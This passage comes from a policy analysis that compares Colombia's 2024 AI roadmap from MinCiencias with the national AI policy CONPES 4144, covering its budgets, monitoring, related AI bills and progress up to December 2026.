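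MinCiencias planned to monitor the roadmap every six months, from the June 2024 report to a closing report with data up to 30 December 2033. That schedule makes 20 reports, five of them due before December 2026.

The ministry had not yet chosen what to measure, so its first monitoring task is to establish indicators for each specific objective. It also proposes regular surveys of public trust in AI and checks on how many women and members of under-represented groups take part in training. For evaluation, it suggests periodic reports on AI adoption in organisations, assessments of AI solutions to social problems, and studies of diversity in the AI workforce. It presents all of these as mechanisms that "may" be used and names no body to run them.

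The surveys of trust would fill a gap in the diagnosis. The adoption reports matter more because the mission depends on them, but the ministry does not say which organisations they would cover or which survey they would use. It also sets no intermediate target, such as an adoption rate for 2028, that could help a government see in time that adoption was falling behind.

Ethics has the weakest monitoring. Two objectives require 100% compliance, one for AI applications and one for data governance. But the proposed "review of the ethical framework" would examine research on ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks, not check whether any application follows them.

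It is unclear whether the ministry produced any of the half-yearly reports or a revised edition of what it called a "living document". It did issue a report on AI in June 2024, the month the first monitoring report was due. That spring, MinCiencias had held regional meetings in cities including Tumaco and Bucaramanga with researchers, public bodies, companies and civil society. The meetings were mainly meant to find out what Colombians knew about AI and how they were using it. Such findings could help build a baseline, but they would not track progress on the objectives.

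The OECD's online register of AI policies provides little further information. Colombia's national contact point added the entry, *Roadmap for the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2025), in July 2025. After an update on 25 December 2025, its overview still read "To be determined", and the link for the action plan led to the ministry's press release from the launch.

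## From the roadmap to the national AI policy, February 2024 to December 2026

Colombia's National Council of Economic and Social Policy approved CONPES 4144, the National Artificial Intelligence Policy, on 14 February 2025, a year and two days after the roadmap's launch. The policy has a budget, deadlines and responsible agencies, all of which the roadmap lacked. But it drops the goal of 50% AI use by 2033, and its action plan does not mention the roadmap.

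### The minister's promise

According to MinCiencias, Yesenia Olaya said at the launch that she wanted the CONPES document to reflect the actions in the roadmap. She hoped it would be approved in August 2024, which would mark the start of carrying out those actions. Public bodies, universities, companies and the regions were to take part in the drafting.

In January, the ministry sought applicants for the High-Level Committee of Experts in AI. The minister announced the ColombIA Inteligente programme, due to start at the end of February, and reported that Colombia had won a place in a UNESCO and European Commission project on the ethical use of AI.

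The policy shows no visible influence from the committee or ColombIA Inteligente. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación (DNP) omits both from its review of earlier AI initiatives, although it describes an older mission of ten international experts that worked in 2021 and 2022. Under the action plan, MinCiencias would create a National Advisory Council of AI Experts in 2025, with much the same task as the 2024 committee. The DNP does not explain how the two bodies would relate.

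### The regional dialogues

From 19 April to 10 May 2024, MinCiencias held regional meetings on artificial intelligence, with help from the DNP and the presidency. Its *Informe de los Diálogos Regionales en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) covers 13 meetings, which began in Tumaco, on the Pacific coast, and continued in Bucaramanga, Villavicencio, Medellín, Yopal, Barranquilla, San Andrés, Ibagué, Zipaquirá, Duitama, Montería, Pereira and Cali. A total of 3,173 people registered, compared with the 73 who had answered the roadmap's citizen consultation.

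At each meeting, participants wrote on sticky notes what they knew about AI, which AI solutions had dealt with problems in their area, and which local problems AI might help to solve. The organisers then explained basic concepts, corrected misconceptions and presented recent advances before asking about barriers to AI and how participants could help overcome them. The first answers therefore reflect what people knew beforehand, but the presentation may have influenced what they wrote about barriers.

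The participants were more varied than the roadmap's respondents but still far from typical of the country. About 39% were women, 51% came from academia and 13% represented civil society. About 8% identified as Afro-Colombian and 3% as indigenous. Only 82 people, or 2.6%, had no internet access, compared with 36.1% of Colombian households in the DANE figures cited in CONPES 4144.

Even in this well-connected group, 41% rated their knowledge of AI as low, 46% as medium and fewer than 13% as high. Knowledge in the wider population is probably lower. When the organisers asked participants about AI solutions in their own area, the most common answer was that they knew of none. Participants named lack of knowledge and training as one of the main barriers.

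The dialogues had a clearer influence on the national policy than the roadmap did. MinCiencias arranged part of its findings around the CONPES document's "problem tree", a diagram that links a problem to its causes and effects. The DNP then used the results in four parts of its diagnosis. For example, it reports that only 17.3% of participants said their institutions had any funding for AI projects, and that 53.2% saw the lack of technology transfer and private-sector collaboration as a significant barrier.

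### The draft and the approved text

The minister had set August 2024 for approval, but that month the DNP produced only a draft, dated 6 August. The council approved the final version six months later. The DNP reports that more than 15 technical meetings, with 150 representatives from different sectors, generated over 200 proposals for action.

The approved text still shows signs of haste. It calls the action plan a "preliminary proposal" and gives MinCiencias "between 2025 and 2025" to create the expert council. It also announces eight half-yearly progress reports, but the table just below lists 12.

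The policy's general objective is to build Colombia's capacity to research, develop, adopt and benefit from AI ethically and sustainably, and so transform its society and economy by 2030. It has six specific objectives, with 25 lines of action and 106 actions to achieve them. The DNP puts the total cost at 479,273 million pesos, roughly 115 million US dollars at the time.

| Objective | Actions | Cost (millions of pesos) | Share of cost |
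|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 6 | 634 | 0.1% |
| Data and infrastructure | 30 | 284,148 | 59.3% |
| Research, development and innovation | 6 | 11,160 | 2.3% |
| Skills and digital talent | 14 | 18,522 | 3.9% |
| Risk mitigation | 21 | 7,759 | 1.6% |
| Use and adoption | 29 | 157,050 | 32.8% |

The largest item corrects a weakness in the roadmap, which identified computing capacity as a regional problem but set no objective for it. CONPES 4144 provides for a national computing strategy by 2030, regional data and computing centres by 2027, and a measure to speed up the construction of very large data centres by 2026. The same objective covers much more general work on internet access, including ten actions on connectivity, several on radio spectrum.

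Ethics and governance, the first area in both documents, receives about 150,000 dollars. Writing guidelines costs far less than building data centres, so the small share does not by itself show that the area is a low priority. But this amount would not pay for regular inspections of AI systems across the country.

The budget is also uncertain. Each agency estimated the cost of its own actions. The money must come from the national budget, within the spending limits already planned for each sector. The council asked agencies to give the actions priority, but its approval did not set aside any new money.

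MinCiencias and MinTIC lead the policy together. By a count of the action plan, MinTIC leads 27 actions and MinCiencias leads ten. The president's administrative office, known as Dapre, is responsible for the central governance task. Other bodies responsible for actions include the health ministry, the national training service and the Caro y Cuervo Institute, which is to run courses on AI and the documentation of languages.

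### What the policy takes from the roadmap

The DNP refers to the roadmap in five sections of CONPES 4144, four of them in the background chapter and one in the diagnosis.

1. **General AI policy.** The DNP notes that the roadmap's launch took place in February 2024 and that it proposes innovation routes for ethical and sustainable adoption. It cites the roadmap, together with CONPES 3975 and the earlier expert mission, as evidence of progress.
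2. **Ethics and governance.** The DNP credits the roadmap with highlighting the need for effective governance structures to ensure that Colombia applies AI ethically to social, economic and environmental problems. It then lists what these structures should cover, including research on ethics and regulation, public participation, ethical audits and education.
3. **Research and innovation.** The DNP cites the roadmap as evidence that AI research needs more support. It writes that the roadmap has "five innovation routes", confusing the 130 routes with the five areas that contain them.
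4. **Environment.** The DNP notes the roadmap's support for using AI to promote environmental sustainability. It adds that Colombia has no initiative to reduce the environmental damage that AI itself causes.
5. **Weak governance.** In the diagnosis, the DNP names the coordination around the roadmap as an example of informal governance, with no legal instrument to define its scope or its place among other bodies.

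The passage on governance structures is the most substantial of the five. Its wording closely follows a sentence in the MinCiencias press release from the launch. It also leads to a task in the action plan, which required Dapre to define a governance model in 2025, put it into practice and then formalise it in a legal instrument. The roadmap had no governance scheme, so it could not have supplied the model.

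Even here, the roadmap was one influence among several, since the DNP also bases its case for formal governance on work by the OECD, UNESCO and CAF. The roadmap may have strengthened that case, but the policy would probably have included the action without it.

### Four proposals traced into CONPES 4144

None of the action plan's 106 actions proposes regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials in route 3 of the roadmap. The DNP mentions sandboxes only as background and notes that the data protection authority's privacy sandbox operated only until 2022. That sandbox followed a recommendation in CONPES 3975, not the roadmap. Its closure would have been a good reason to propose a successor.

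The policy comes closer to adopting the roadmap's proposal for ethical audits. The DNP credits the idea to the roadmap and writes in its diagnosis that Colombia has no adequate way to check whether AI systems comply with ethical principles. One line of action therefore covers verification, but its three actions are rules or guidelines for national public bodies, recommendations for companies and universities, and a strategy to involve local governments between 2028 and 2030. None of them creates an auditor or requires an audit. The governance model must include ways to evaluate the policy's ethical impact, which is different from inspecting individual AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring.

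The roadmap set a target for women's participation but included no measures to reach it. CONPES 4144 includes some related actions, which aim to make data more representative and to prevent gender-based violence involving deepfakes and other AI tools. These could help women who use AI or are harmed by its misuse, but none sets a goal for women in AI courses, jobs or research. The DNP does not link any of this work to the roadmap. It reports that 6.21% of women and 8.35% of men can use a specialised programming language, and compares the women's figure with a national average of 9.3%. These figures cannot all describe the same population, because the average would have to lie between the figures for women and men.

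CONPES 4144 drops the 50% adoption goal and sets no other national adoption rate to reach by 2030, although it has an objective on use and adoption with almost a third of the money. Instead of the roadmap's 21% baseline, the DNP reports that 12% of firms used AI in 2020. This figure averages the rates of different industries, so it may differ from the share of all firms.

The DNP provides a figure missing from the roadmap, the share of public bodies using AI. It reports that 23.82% of 5,034 bodies said they had used AI in digital innovation in 2022. It also gives the count as 1,119 bodies, which would be only 22.2%, so one of the numbers is wrong. The DNP warns that the bodies assessed themselves and that some of their examples involved other digital technologies.

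Other actions resemble the roadmap but do not credit it. The energy ministry is to build digital twins, the transport ministry is to predict climate damage to roads, and MinCiencias is to apply mission-oriented policy to AI in the bioeconomy and renewable energy. MinCiencias helped prepare CONPES 4144, so some ideas may well have come from the roadmap. But the DNP's diagnosis of these sectors relies mainly on the ministries' own plans, which are a more likely source for many of the actions. None of the actions involves facial recognition in public spaces, and the closest is a study of real-time monitoring in transport, meant to improve road safety.

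### The two documents compared

| | Roadmap | CONPES 4144 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal by one ministry, with no known act adopting it | National policy approved by the council, but not a law |
| Horizon | 2024 to 2033 | 2025 to 2030 |
| Main target | 50% of organisations using AI responsibly | Stronger national capacities, with no adoption rate |
| Measures | 130 innovation routes | 106 actions |
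| Money | No costs | 479,273 million pesos, from agencies' budgets |
| Responsible bodies | None assigned to the routes | A lead agency for each action |
| Deadlines | None for individual routes | A period for each action |
| Monitoring | 20 half-yearly reports planned, with no indicators chosen | 12 half-yearly dates, with the DNP to compile and publish progress |

CONPES 4144 is much easier to carry out and check than the roadmap. For example, it gave MinCiencias until the end of 2025 to propose giving AI projects priority for research tax benefits. The roadmap has a more ambitious goal and, at least in principle, a simpler test of success. A government could complete all 106 actions in CONPES 4144, many of which are guides, studies and strategies, without much effect on how many organisations use AI or how responsibly they use it.

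The DNP treats the roadmap as an existing achievement and does not say that CONPES 4144 replaces it. It notes that CONPES 3975 ended in 2022 but gives no end date for the roadmap. Formally, the roadmap therefore remains a ministry's strategy until 2033. It did not become national policy, because the council approved the 106 actions in CONPES 4144 and not the roadmap's 130 routes. In practice, CONPES 4144 has replaced it as the government's working plan for AI.

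The transition only partly met the minister's standard. Colombia got its CONPES document six months late. The document includes several of the roadmap's general concerns, but the roadmap's specific actions are hard to find in it.

### The AI bills

Binding duties for companies would need a law, since CONPES 4144 offers private organisations only recommendations on ethics.

The DNP counted at least seven AI bills in Congress in the 2023–2024 legislative year. Some regulated systems according to their risk, some relied on self-regulation, and others dealt with particular uses or mixed these approaches. The DNP took the number and variety of the bills as a sign that Colombia had not agreed on its priorities.

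The roadmap had a modest role in this debate. Legislators used it as background in the explanatory text of one 2024 bill, but such text creates no obligations. In 2025, MinCiencias introduced its own AI bill, a more direct way to turn its ideas into binding rules.

The fate of the ministry's bill is unclear. Under Colombia's constitution, an ordinary bill lapses if it has not had its first debate by the end of the legislative year in June, and Congress cannot consider any bill for more than two legislative years. A bill from 2025 has therefore passed, lapsed or reached its final year.

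### Progress by December 2026 and the new government

Nearly half of the actions in CONPES 4144 are due by the end of 2026. Agencies had to finish 19 actions in 2025 and another 29 in 2026, by a count of the deadlines in the action plan. The 2025 actions include the governance model, the expert council and the ethical guidelines for public bodies. The 2026 actions include a study of AI's effects on the labour market, technical guidelines on its energy use, and a shared data space that would let people move their personal data between services.

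MinCiencias has a particularly early schedule, with eight of its ten actions due by the end of 2026. Only its regional research centres and its strategy for public understanding of AI run longer.

It is unclear how many of these actions the agencies have completed. The DNP's timetable called for progress reports in June and December 2025 and June 2026, with a fourth due in December 2026. Those reports matter more than the deadlines, but the governance model matters most because it should determine how the government coordinates and evaluates the rest of the policy.

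The roadmap has even less of a public record. Its overview in the OECD's register still read "To be determined" ten months after the council approved CONPES 4144.

A new government took office in August 2026, and its position on the two documents is also unclear. CONPES 4144 stays in place after a change of president unless the council amends or replaces it. But the policy depends on agencies finding money in their budgets each year, so a government that lost interest could leave it unfunded without repealing it. The roadmap has even less protection, because a new science minister could stop using it.

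The new government must also send Congress a national development plan for 2026 to 2030 by early February 2027. The DNP tied CONPES 4144 to the previous plan, which made digital technologies such as AI a central theme. The next plan will show whether AI is still a central theme and whether the remaining actions are likely to be funded.
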